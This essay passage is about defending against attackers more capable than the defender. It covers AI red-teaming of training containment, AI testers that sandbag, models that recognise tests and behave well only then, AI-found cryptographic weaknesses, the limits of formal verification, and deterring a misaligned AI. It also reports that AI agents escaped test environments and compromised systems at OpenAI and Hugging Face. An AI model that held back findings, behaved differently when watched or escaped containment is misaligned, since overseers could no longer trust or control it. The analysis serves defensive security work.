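If human testers are too weak to test a system, its developer can use an AI as capable as the expected attacker. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the containment around its training runs, and strengthened its defences before it resumed frontier training. In November, OpenAI reported that it now does such testing continually.

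This comes closer than any human team to testing against the attacker OpenAI is worried about, since that attacker may be one of its own models. The tests can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI has to repeat them whenever it trains a stronger one.

Relying on a weaker red team also requires some reason to trust the tester. If an AI tester reports a way out, engineers can repeat the attack to see whether it works. If it reports nothing, they have no similar way to check whether it found no weakness or held back. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Panfilov and colleagues expect it to become a bigger problem as developers rely more on automated testers.

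Engineers can look for sandbagging by planting weaknesses and counting how many the tester reports. If they plant 20 and it reports 19, they get a rough estimate of 95% for d, the chance of finding a weakness that exists. However, people can plant only weaknesses they understand, so the estimate may be far too high for subtler ones. A dishonest tester that could recognise the planted weaknesses might also report all of them but not report a real one.

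Using several testers from different developers would help, because they would be less likely to share a motive for hiding something. It would help less if they had the same blind spots. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Goel and others argue that similarities between models undermine the use of one to oversee another.

A capable tester can also be dangerous to run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal security tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. To test whether its containment works, a developer therefore needs containment it already trusts. It can reduce this problem by starting with weaker testers and small experiments, but the final tests have to use a model strong enough to be a threat.

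### Systems that behave differently under test

OpenAI's containment tests target computers and software, which should behave the same in a test as in a real attack. But when a developer tests whether a model will misbehave, the model may be able to recognise the test. Guards at nuclear plants could also recognise tests, because they knew roughly when the mock attack would come, and the plants' owners had time to strengthen their defences beforehand.

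Testing can miss a modest rate of misbehaviour entirely if the model recognises most of the tests. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 1% of real situations of a certain kind. If it can't tell tests from real use, the chance that 1,000 tests reveal no harmful action is about 1 in 23,000. If it instead recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the rate of harmful actions in testing falls to 0.05%, and the chance that 1,000 tests reveal none rises to about 61%.

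Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, because the developer would need 20 times as many to expect the same number of harmful actions. If the model recognised every test, no number would be enough. It is better to make the tests harder to recognise, for example by basing them on real work, and to keep watching the model after its release. Giving a nuclear plant less notice of a mock attack serves the same purpose. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, as Lindsey's team at Anthropic does, but this helps only if they can detect there that the model has noticed the test or is concealing something.

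A more capable model will probably be better at spotting tests. If the developer then sees fewer harmful actions from one generation of models to the next, it may be unable to tell whether the models have become safer or better at spotting tests.

### Extrapolating from smaller gaps

Developers could also measure how attack success changes across the range of abilities they can test, then estimate what a stronger attacker would achieve. Panfilov and colleagues had some success with this. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 model family closely predicted how well attacks would work on newer Google and OpenAI models not used in the fitting.

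Their forecast for human testers extrapolates further from the evidence. The strongest AI tester in the study scored about 62% on the exam, well below the 89.8% they assumed for a person. The forecast therefore assumes that only the capability gap between tester and target matters, so that a tester at 90% facing a target at 95% would do about as well as a weaker tester facing a correspondingly weaker target. This may be true of the methods they tested, but it would fail if more capable attackers could use kinds of attack that weaker ones can't.

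In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes rigorous safety cases difficult. If new abilities appear at each level, a smooth trend across earlier levels may not continue.

Even if a defender can't reliably forecast a stronger attacker's success rate, it can still learn from how the rate changes with red-team skill. The laboratory could test the same defence with a weak, a medium and a strong team, giving each the same time and access. If they get the file in 2%, 5% and 11% of attempts, success is still rising with skill, so 11% is probably too low for an attacker stronger than all of them, though nobody can say by how much. If all three succeed about 2% of the time, extra skill within that range has made little difference. That result is more encouraging, but an attacker with a method unknown to all three teams could still succeed much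 more often.

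## Do fixed limits hold against a more intelligent attacker?

A defender doesn't have to guess how good an unknown method might be if some limit applies to every method. Cryptographers' proofs work this way, since they cover any program that runs for at most a certain number of steps. But such a proof protects people only if the attacker can't get more access or computing power than the defender assumed, and if the mathematical problem behind the proof is as hard as people think. A more intelligent attacker is more likely to discover that one of these assumptions is false.

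### The air conditioner and the lump of lead

Suppose someone in the tenth century had to guess how a person in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest building it somewhere colder or sending a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner, which relies on facts about pressure and electricity that nobody knew then. Even if they imagined the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to think the machine would cool anything.

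An AI with what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability would have the same advantage over people today. A defender could read its whole plan and still approve it, because the plan would look pointless or harmless.

People who expect advanced AI to be like this point out that people in the tenth and twentieth centuries had the same kind of brain, yet a thousand years of learning made this much difference. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know every fact that matters. Some subjects are also poorly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep finding unexpected ways to influence each other.

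Other subjects leave much less room for surprises. Tic-tac-toe is one, as long as a smarter player can't manipulate its opponent. Chemistry is another. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and understand why they hold, so they can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold by mixing non-radioactive chemicals, however clever the recipe. There is even weak evidence that undiscovered physics doesn't allow faster-than-light travel, because if it did, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us.

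Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different subjects. A defender needs to know which kind of subject a particular defence relies on, and the answer can depend on the exact wording of the claim. For example, it is still true that chemicals can't turn lead into gold, but physicists at CERN have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold using a particle accelerator. Anyone who had relied on the looser claim that nobody can turn lead into gold would have been wrong.

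### How HAWK lost half its strength

Cryptography in 2026 is a good test of fixed limits because its rules are exact and people can often check an attack by running it. Its hardness assumptions had always rested partly on people's failed attempts to solve certain problems, which are weaker evidence if few people tried. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a November paper on AI codebreaking, lists "ending security by scarcity of human attention" among the opportunities for the field.

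HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to be secure even against quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. The model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

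The attack cut HAWK's effective key length roughly in half, which reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. Each binary digit doubles the work, so going from 128 digits to 64 reduces it from 2^128 steps to 2^64. At 10^18 steps a second, the attack would take about 18 seconds instead of 10^13 years.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Birch describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on a single server. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

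A better method of attack is harder to offset than a faster computer. Twenty more bits of key offset a computer that is a million times faster, but if a new method halves a key's effective length, the defender has to double the key, which means adding 128 bits for a scheme with 128 bits of strength. HAWK's users could have doubled their keys, but that would have removed most of the scheme's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

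Unlike the air conditioner, the attack on HAWK was something cryptographers could understand but had not found. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Claude found one, and cryptographers could follow and check the attack once Anthropic showed it to them. One of the two AI agents that worked on the idea had dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

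Claude also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. Nobody has broken the full cipher, so researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the safety margin is. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it would need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice.

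At first Claude wouldn't attempt the AES problem because it thought the published attacks couldn't be improved. The researchers had to urge it several times to look for something new. A hardness assumption can discourage people, and apparently AIs too, from making the attempts that would test it.

People also break cryptographic schemes without help from AI. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant methods, turned out to be so weak that a laptop could break it in an hour. HAWK's failure therefore suggests that two years of review by human experts is a weaker test than it seemed, rather than that AI has made hardness assumptions unreliable for the first time.

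### False assumptions that hardly mattered

Other assumptions failed in 2026 with almost no practical effect. Computer scientists had long believed that no method could be much faster than the textbook ones for two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n^3 steps.

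In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, disproved both beliefs with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. It brings the exponents down from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the saving is:

1 − (10^9)^(−0.0008) = 1.6%

For the new exponent to halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even the 10^376 figure ignores the extra work in each step of a more complicated method.

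The way these assumptions failed is relevant to any defender, even though these problems are not the ones that keep internet traffic secret. Researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could never beat the textbook methods. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, because it first converts the problem into counting triangles in a network. The two authors had tried related approaches before without success. Because researchers had linked dozens of other problems to these by reductions, the discovery made many of them easier at once.

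OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also in October, had an even smaller effect. The hypothesis concerns how quickly the work of solving certain logic puzzles must grow with their size, and many other results depend on it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm simply tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit.

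When an assumption turns out to be false, a scheme may lose half its effective key length, or nothing may change in practice. A defender needs to know how far off the assumption was at the sizes people use. But a small first improvement in the attack doesn't guarantee that later ones will be small.

### Which systems still stand

On 30 November, outside cryptographers assessed new results from Anthropic about lattices, the mathematical objects behind the main standards designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that a quantum computer could solve some of the underlying problems much faster than people had believed, if the problems were large enough. At the sizes in use, the new attack is far slower than the old ones, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to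 break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use these standards to do nothing for now, because the risk of making a mistake while changing systems in a hurry is greater. ML-KEM already works in most web browsers and servers. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and thinks the main question is whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

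In the same work, Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without special structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that such systems are secure. A failed attack by a strong AI lowers the chance of a hidden weakness more than a failed attack by people who would probably have missed it. CIRG wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each, since a failure is hard to interpret without this information.

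Attacks on older systems made more progress that autumn. An RSA key gets stronger as the product of its two primes gets longer. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit product using Claude and idle graphics processors. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents and human cryptographers had found two ways to make 1,024-bit keys easier to attack, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring the keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Most experts had long regarded 1,024 bits as too short, so these results confirmed a known problem and made it more urgent.

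On 2 December, the US National Security Agency revealed that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

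Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that they haven't disclosed whether the discoveries merely weaken those systems or break them completely. This leaves the following picture in early December:

| System | What it does | Public state of the attacks |
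|---|---|---|
| AES | Encrypts data with a shared key | No practical attack on the full cipher |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Agree on keys and sign data, with protection against quantum computers | No practical attack; the December weaknesses don't apply |
| RSA with 2,048 digits or more, and elliptic-curve systems | Do the same jobs in older software | No practical attack made public; the December weaknesses might apply |
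| RSA with 1,024 digits | Survives in some old equipment | Increasingly affordable for well-equipped attackers |

The disclosures came with advice to move to post-quantum systems faster. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weaknesses are in the older systems being replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

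None of these discoveries affects Shannon's one-time pad, because his proof that it is secure doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. The pad's long keys are still inconvenient.

As a less demanding precaution, CIRG recommends combining two schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5% chance of failing in the next ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. However, a single capable AI could work on both problems, and an advance in its general mathematical ability would threaten both schemes. The chance of losing both is therefore probably higher than 0.25%, though it can't exceed the 5% risk of relying on either one alone. CIRG also wants designers to make schemes easy to replace. That helps protect future messages, but not a secret that someone has already copied in encrypted form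 and can keep until a better attack is found.

### Keys that leaked through the clock

An attacker can also succeed without disproving anything. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that how long a computer takes to do its calculations can reveal its secret key. Seven years later, David Brumley and Dan Boneh used this method to recover a private key from a web server over a local network. The mathematics of the cipher stayed intact, but the security definition covered only the encrypted messages and number of computing steps available to the attacker, and left out timing measurements. Cryptographers call such leaks side channels, and others come from power use, radio emissions or sound.

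Programmers can prevent many timing leaks by writing code that takes equally long whatever the key is, but only after somebody has noticed that time matters. A cryptographer in 1990 could have understood the idea in a few minutes, so it was not as far out of reach as the air conditioner. But the proofs people relied on did not cover timing, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Ordinary programming mistakes cause the same kind of failure. Before Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in the mathematics of ciphers, it had found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound methods incorrectly. A smarter attacker may be better at finding faults in the hardness assumption, the program or the physical machine, so the defender has to worry about all three.

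AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026, including the hack of Hugging Face in July, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Some researchers want to give AI systems guarantees like those in cryptography. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

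For the laboratory's email assistant, the world model might cover the mail server, the network and the file server, and the specification might be that the secret file never leaves the building. If the verifier proves this, the staff don't need to know how clever the assistant is, because the proof covers everything it could do within the model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made this argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023), reasoning that even a superintelligence can't do something that is provably impossible.

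The weak point is the phrase "within the model". Suppose the proof limits the chance of losing the file to one in a million, and the staff think there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something the assistant could use. Then:

P(loss) ≤ P(loss if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

P(loss) ≤ 0.0001% + 2%

The total is about 2%. It would stay there even if the verifier improved the proof to one in a billion, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model. A smarter assistant would raise the total, since it could use omissions that a weaker one would never notice.

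Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the serious dangers of AI involve things nobody can model well enough for a proof, such as biology and human behaviour. A proof that an AI will never help cause an epidemic would need a model of how people catch diseases and how they respond to what the AI tells them. Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine is worth little unless someone can inspect the real machine and confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

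Supporters can answer part of this. A model doesn't have to be fully accurate if its errors overstate the danger. The staff could assume that any message from the assistant might persuade any technician to do anything, and look for a design that is safe even then. They could also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch the assistant off when they differ. But very cautious assumptions may rule out every useful design, and switching the assistant off works only if the first sign of a mismatch comes before the harm.

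seL4, the core of an operating system and one of the best-known pieces of proven software, shows what proofs achieve and what they leave out. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code does what its specification requires, which rules out whole families of programming errors that are common elsewhere. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly and does not cover leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws through which many common processors could leak secrets by timing. The seL4 proof still held, but a user who had taken it to mean that no secret could leak would have been mistaken.

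Formal guarantees therefore look most promising for small mechanisms in well-understood settings, such as a cable that can carry data in only one direction. An engineer can inspect every part of the cable, so a formal model of it is less likely to leave something out. The case is much weaker for an AI that talks to people, because human behaviour is far less well understood than chemistry.

Even a small mechanism can be useful against a very capable AI if everything the AI does has to pass through it. Suppose the staff let an AI answer only "yes" or "no" to questions they have written themselves. The AI would have little opportunity to persuade anyone, and the staff could see this without a theory of psychology. However, the restriction would also remove most of the AI's usefulness.

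### Taking a piece off the board

Some people argue that limits on an attacker's resources matter more than its intelligence. Chess provides some measurements, because a strong program can start a game with fewer pieces than its human opponent. Grandmasters have played several matches of this kind:

| Year | Program and opponent | Program's handicap | Score (program first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka against Jaan Ehlvest | One pawn | 5½–2½ |
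| 2016 | Komodo against Hikaru Nakamura | Varied, including a pawn, or a rook in exchange for a knight or bishop | 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo against David Smerdon | One knight | 1–5 |

A pawn wasn't enough to save Ehlvest, but a knight was plenty for Smerdon. The rating system that chess players use shows how large a change this is. It predicts a player's share of the points from d, the number of rating points by which the opponent is stronger:

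expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

If the program is 900 rating points stronger, a rough figure for a grandmaster's disadvantage, the person should score about 0.6%. Smerdon scored 83%, which the formula predicts for someone about 280 points stronger than the opponent, so the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, but luck can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

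Smerdon's win against Komodo is good evidence that an attacker can be far more skilled than the defender and still lose because it lacks resources. It also shows how hard it is to know when a limit is tight enough. Komodo was built to play ordinary chess against opponents as strong as itself. Programmers later trained versions of another program, Leela, to start without a piece and set problems that a person is likely to get wrong. By 2025, one such version was beating grandmasters in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, even though it started without a knight, the same handicap as in Smerdon's match. The attacker had learned to use its remaining pieces better, and the defender had less time to think.

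Smerdon's result would also be poor for many defenders. A chess player can lose a game and still win the match, but the laboratory loses its secret file if a single attack succeeds. If it stopped each attack with a probability of 83%, it would stop ten in a row only about 16% of the time.

Chess is closed in other ways that favour the person with the extra knight. Both players can see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and the program can replace its missing knight only by moving a pawn all the way to the far side. Outside chess, an attacker can acquire resources much more easily, so a defender who relies on a handicap has to make sure that it lasts. An AI that starts without money might earn or steal some, and one without hands can pay or persuade a person to do physical tasks for it.

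Players also knew roughly what a knight was worth from centuries of play. Nobody has comparable experience with taking away an AI's internet access or its ability to send messages. The laboratory could start to gain it by testing several models of increasing strength under the same restriction, and then under tighter ones, to see how much of a restriction each gain in ability cancels out. As with Leela, the answer might change if someone trained a model specifically to work around the restriction.

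## What each approach costs, and who answers for the attacks left out

When a more capable AI forces the laboratory to tighten its restrictions, the staff lose some of what made the AI useful. That loss is a drawback of the defence, along with the money and time it takes. Anyone choosing between the four kinds of specification also has to consider whether people could tell that the work was finished.

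| Specification | Money and time | Lost usefulness | When the work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario list | Modest for each attack, but more as the list grows | Usually small, since each defence is narrow | When every listed attack fails, though the list may have gaps |
| Set level of capability | High, and higher whenever officials raise the level | Moderate, from searches, guards and restricted access | When the site passes its tests, until the next revision |
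| Mathematical limit | Years of expert work at the start, then little for each user | Small for encryption, large for an AI confined to what people can model | When someone has checked the proof, if its assumptions hold |
| No limit | Unknown for AI, because nobody has a finished design | Possibly very large | Nobody knows how to tell |

American nuclear plants give some idea of what it costs to meet a set level. GAO reports an industry estimate that security improvements after 11 September 2001 had cost over $1.2 billion by June 2004, or about $18 million for each of 65 sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the design basis threat (DBT) in April 2003 and gave the plants 18 months to comply, so the owners knew what they had to defend against and by when.

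*SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, cites the case of seL4, whose proofs did not protect it from Spectre. The people relying on those proofs had more work to do, although a proof seems to establish even more firmly that the work is done.

The tradeoffs of protecting against an attacker without limits are the hardest to estimate. Shannon showed that a message can have this protection if its key is as long as the message. But a developer who restricts an AI until nobody can imagine it doing harm may end up with an AI that does nothing.

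### Why defences pile up

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why it is so hard to know when to stop. Although a successful attack proves that a system was insecure, no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack that breaks it may still come later.

Suppose an adviser tells the laboratory's staff that the secret file isn't safe unless they line the server room with metal to block radio signals. To prove the adviser wrong, they would need to point to a server that is safe without the lining, which they can't do because being safe includes being safe in the future. If ten years pass without a theft, the adviser can say that the lining worked or, if the staff never installed it, that the attack hasn't come yet. But a single theft from the lined room would refute the claim that a metal lining is enough to protect the file.

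New information can therefore give the staff a reason to add a defence, but it can never prove that one is unnecessary. Herley compares this to a ratchet. He says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and that even this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

Saying only that a measure improves security doesn't help much. If people with and without the measure do equally well, its supporters can reply that it is a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, or that the attack is rare. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to watch millions of users for several years to see any difference.

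Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The adviser could say that a red team with a radio receiver in the car park will get data out of an unlined room but not a lined one. The staff could test that, but not a claim about what "a sufficiently motivated attacker" would do, because the adviser can always say that the attackers so far weren't motivated enough. A claim about a sufficiently intelligent AI has the same fault, so someone who plans against such an AI has no rule for when to stop adding measures.

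Without such a rule, people can end up with instructions that nobody could follow. Using a different random password for each account is sensible, because a thief who gets one can't use it elsewhere. But Herley cites a calculation for someone with 100 accounts and a 40-bit password for each. That person would have to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and about 525 more for which password belongs to which account, which together is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

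People who can't take every precaution also need to know which ones matter most, but they can't use untestable claims to compare them. Herley cites a survey in which 231 computer security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users was important. He is less worried about one-time measures, such as formally checking a piece of software, than about those that take effort every day.

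### Losses that nobody can correct

Security researchers often say that people should learn from attacks as they happen. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories improve when someone finds a counterexample. It suggests that security claims should develop the same way.

This method works well for software that engineers can repair the next day. It works poorly for the laboratory, which has only one secret to lose, and not at all against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. When a loss is permanent, a defender has to adopt some measures before there is evidence that they are necessary. Herley partly allows for this, writing that neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very high-value targets.

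But even if the staff accept that they should spend more than the evidence strictly supports, they still have to decide how much more, and two common decision rules can lead to very different amounts.

Suppose that losing the file would cost the laboratory $20 million, and that there is a 1% chance each year that a very capable attacker tries to steal it. The staff have three options, with invented costs that include lost work:

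| Option | Yearly cost | Loss if the attacker comes | Expected total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present defences | $0.1 million | $20 million | $0.3 million | $20.1 million |
| Split the file between two servers | $0.4 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | $10.4 million |
| Take the file offline | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

The expected total is the yearly cost plus 1% of the loss, and it is lowest with the present defences. Someone who wants the lowest worst-case total would instead take the file offline, which rules out the large loss but costs over three times as much in an average year.

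Minimising expected loss requires an estimate of the chance of an attack, and the best defence can depend on that estimate. In this example, the present defences are best if the chance is below 3%, splitting the file is best between 3% and 6%, and taking the file offline is best above 6%. If nobody can say whether a smarter attacker is a 1% risk or a 10% risk, defenders can't use this rule to choose among the three.

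Minimising the worst loss requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when an attacker is hard to predict. For the same reason, the rule would require the staff to take the file offline even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion. It also fails if an attacker without limits could steal even the offline file. The worst totals would then be $20.1 million, $20.4 million and $21 million, and under the rule the staff would keep the present defences because they are cheapest. Anyone who uses this rule has to assume some limit on the attacker, or every defence looks like a waste of money.

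The two rules agree more often when the loss is enormous. If the losses in the table were a thousand times larger and the yearly costs stayed the same, taking the file offline would have the lowest expected total unless the chance of an attack was below about 0.006% a year. People who worry about permanent disasters can therefore justify spending a lot without a special rule, as long as they have some reason to think that the chance isn't tiny and that the measure they want to pay for would work.

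### When an attack stops being worth the effort

So far the chance of an attack has been fixed, but an attacker may lose interest if the defences are good. Majumdar and Chavan, who used a model of testing and repair to show when a list of attacks can become complete, also work out how much a defender should spend when the attacker responds to the defences.

The defender moves first and chooses two speeds. One is the rate m at which it finds and fixes weaknesses before anyone uses them. The other is the rate μ at which it ends a break-in, so that a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both and then decides how much effort, a, to put into finding a weakness. Each unit of effort costs c and adds r to the attacker's rate of discovery. The two sides are in a race, and the attacker's chance of winning it is:

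P(break-in) = ra / (ra + m)

The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside, so its expected profit is:

profit = (v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Further effort brings in less and less, so if the first bit doesn't pay, none does. The attacker therefore gives up when:

m × μ ≥ vr / c

Faster repair helps deter the attacker because it makes a successful break-in less valuable. In the paper's main example, v is 4, r and c are both 1, and the defender's two speeds, m and μ, start at 1. The product of m and μ has to reach 4, so the defender could double both speeds or quadruple either one.

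Whether it should do so depends on the price. The defender in the example loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker is inside. These are its best choices at several prices for raising each speed by one unit:

| Price of faster discovery | Price of faster repair | What to buy | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 7 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
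| 3 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Some of both | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Enough of both to stop the attack | 0% | 0 |

In the fourth row, the defender could stop the attack completely by spending about 3.43, but spending 1.40 and accepting an expected loss of 1.63 brings the total to only 3.03. A defender can therefore be right to leave some risk in place even when it could afford to remove it. In general, it should keep buying each kind of protection until the next unit costs more than it saves.

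This is the sort of stopping rule that Herley found missing, but to use it the defender has to make assumptions about what the attacker would gain, how good the attacker is at finding weaknesses and what the effort costs. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to real attacks.

### Whether an AI would give up

The model doesn't treat AI attackers separately, but it works fairly well for a criminal who uses AI to make money. If AI makes the criminal's effort ten times as productive and a tenth as expensive, vr/c rises from 4 to 400, and the defender would need both speeds at 20 instead of 2. However, AI may also lower the defender's prices, so it is unclear who gains overall.

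The model fits the laboratory's secret file less well. Quick repair discourages an attacker who profits from every extra day inside, but a thief who copies the file gets its full value at once. If that value is V, then by the same reasoning the thief gives up only when m ≥ Vr/c. Faster repair therefore can't replace finding weaknesses first, either for the file or for any other attack that does permanent harm as soon as it succeeds.

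A misaligned AI inside a company is the hardest case. Its attack may cost it nothing, because the company pays for the computing. As c approaches zero, vr/c grows without limit, so no defence is strong enough to make the attack unprofitable. The company can try to add a penalty by promising to retrain or shut down any AI it catches. This might work on an AI that wants to keep its present goals and expects to be left alone if it behaves. An AI that expects to be replaced next month anyway would lose much less by being caught.

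Deterrence assumes that the AI weighs gains against costs and judges its chances correctly. A developer who doesn't know what an AI wants can't know what would deter it, so deterrence is a weak basis for planning against such an AI. It is more useful against people who might misuse an AI.

### Where the nuclear regulator drew the line

Attacks that a defender doesn't cover become someone else's responsibility. Under the IAEA's guide, the State is mainly responsible for attackers above the design basis threat, because a plant's operator might lack the means to respond to them. The State should have a contingency plan for such attackers and coordinate it with the operator's plan, because the operator may still have to help stop the attack or limit the damage.

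The IAEA accepts that cost will affect which attacks a defender must prepare for. American auditors found in 2006 that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether officials changed those requirements because of the threat or because of the cost.

In January 2003, the NRC's threat analysts sent a draft of the new DBT to other agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, representing the industry, objected to the size of the truck bomb, to several weapons and to the assumption that a violent insider might take part. It wrote that one weapon would make the plants' bulletproof shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. For all 65 sites, that comes to at most $455 million at first and $130 million a year after that.

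The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. GAO notes that the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of it, and that terrorists had rarely used those weapons, for instance. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process made it appear that the analysts had settled on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against. The analysts did keep the violent insider and one of the weapons despite the industry's objections, which suggests that they weren't simply following its wishes.

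The commissioners later removed that weapon and one other. One commissioner argued that only "an enemy of the United States" would use such weapons. A 1967 rule, written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind, says that plants need not defend against such an enemy. Another commissioner agreed that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably meet it. A third would have kept both weapons and thought plants could afford to defend against one of them. The commissioners never defined what counted as reasonable, or said how much weight to give to cost or to help from the police and the military. The Energy Department's DBT for comparable sites included several weapons that the NRC's did not.

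In its defence, the NRC said it had collected the industry's comments while still studying the intelligence because plants needed better security quickly after September 2001, and that it had since gone back to finishing its proposals before asking for comments. This is a fair explanation of the timing. Its other argument, that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement and that their voting records gave their reasons, is less convincing. GAO agreed that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for private guards, but without criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether the commissioners thought an attack was unlikely or too expensive to stop.

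### Attacks from the air

The most obvious omission was an attack by aircraft, the method used on 11 September 2001. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the new rule asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider steel shields around plants, which supporters called "beamhenges", or similar barriers. The NRC explains the omission in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final version of the rule.

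The NRC answered that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons, which a private guard force shouldn't have. A plant's operator would also need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and its fire might hit the surrounding community. The NRC therefore held that stopping such an attack was the responsibility of the armed forces and the agencies that protect airports and airlines, while the plants would have to limit the damage after a crash. Its studies of a few plants found it unlikely that a large airliner would both damage the reactor's core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

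This is a strong argument against giving missiles to power companies, but a weaker one against steel shields, which don't require a company to shoot at anyone. The NRC instead rejected the shields on the grounds that the measures for limiting damage were sufficient. Nearly two decades later, in July 2026, the rule still described attackers who arrive by land or water.

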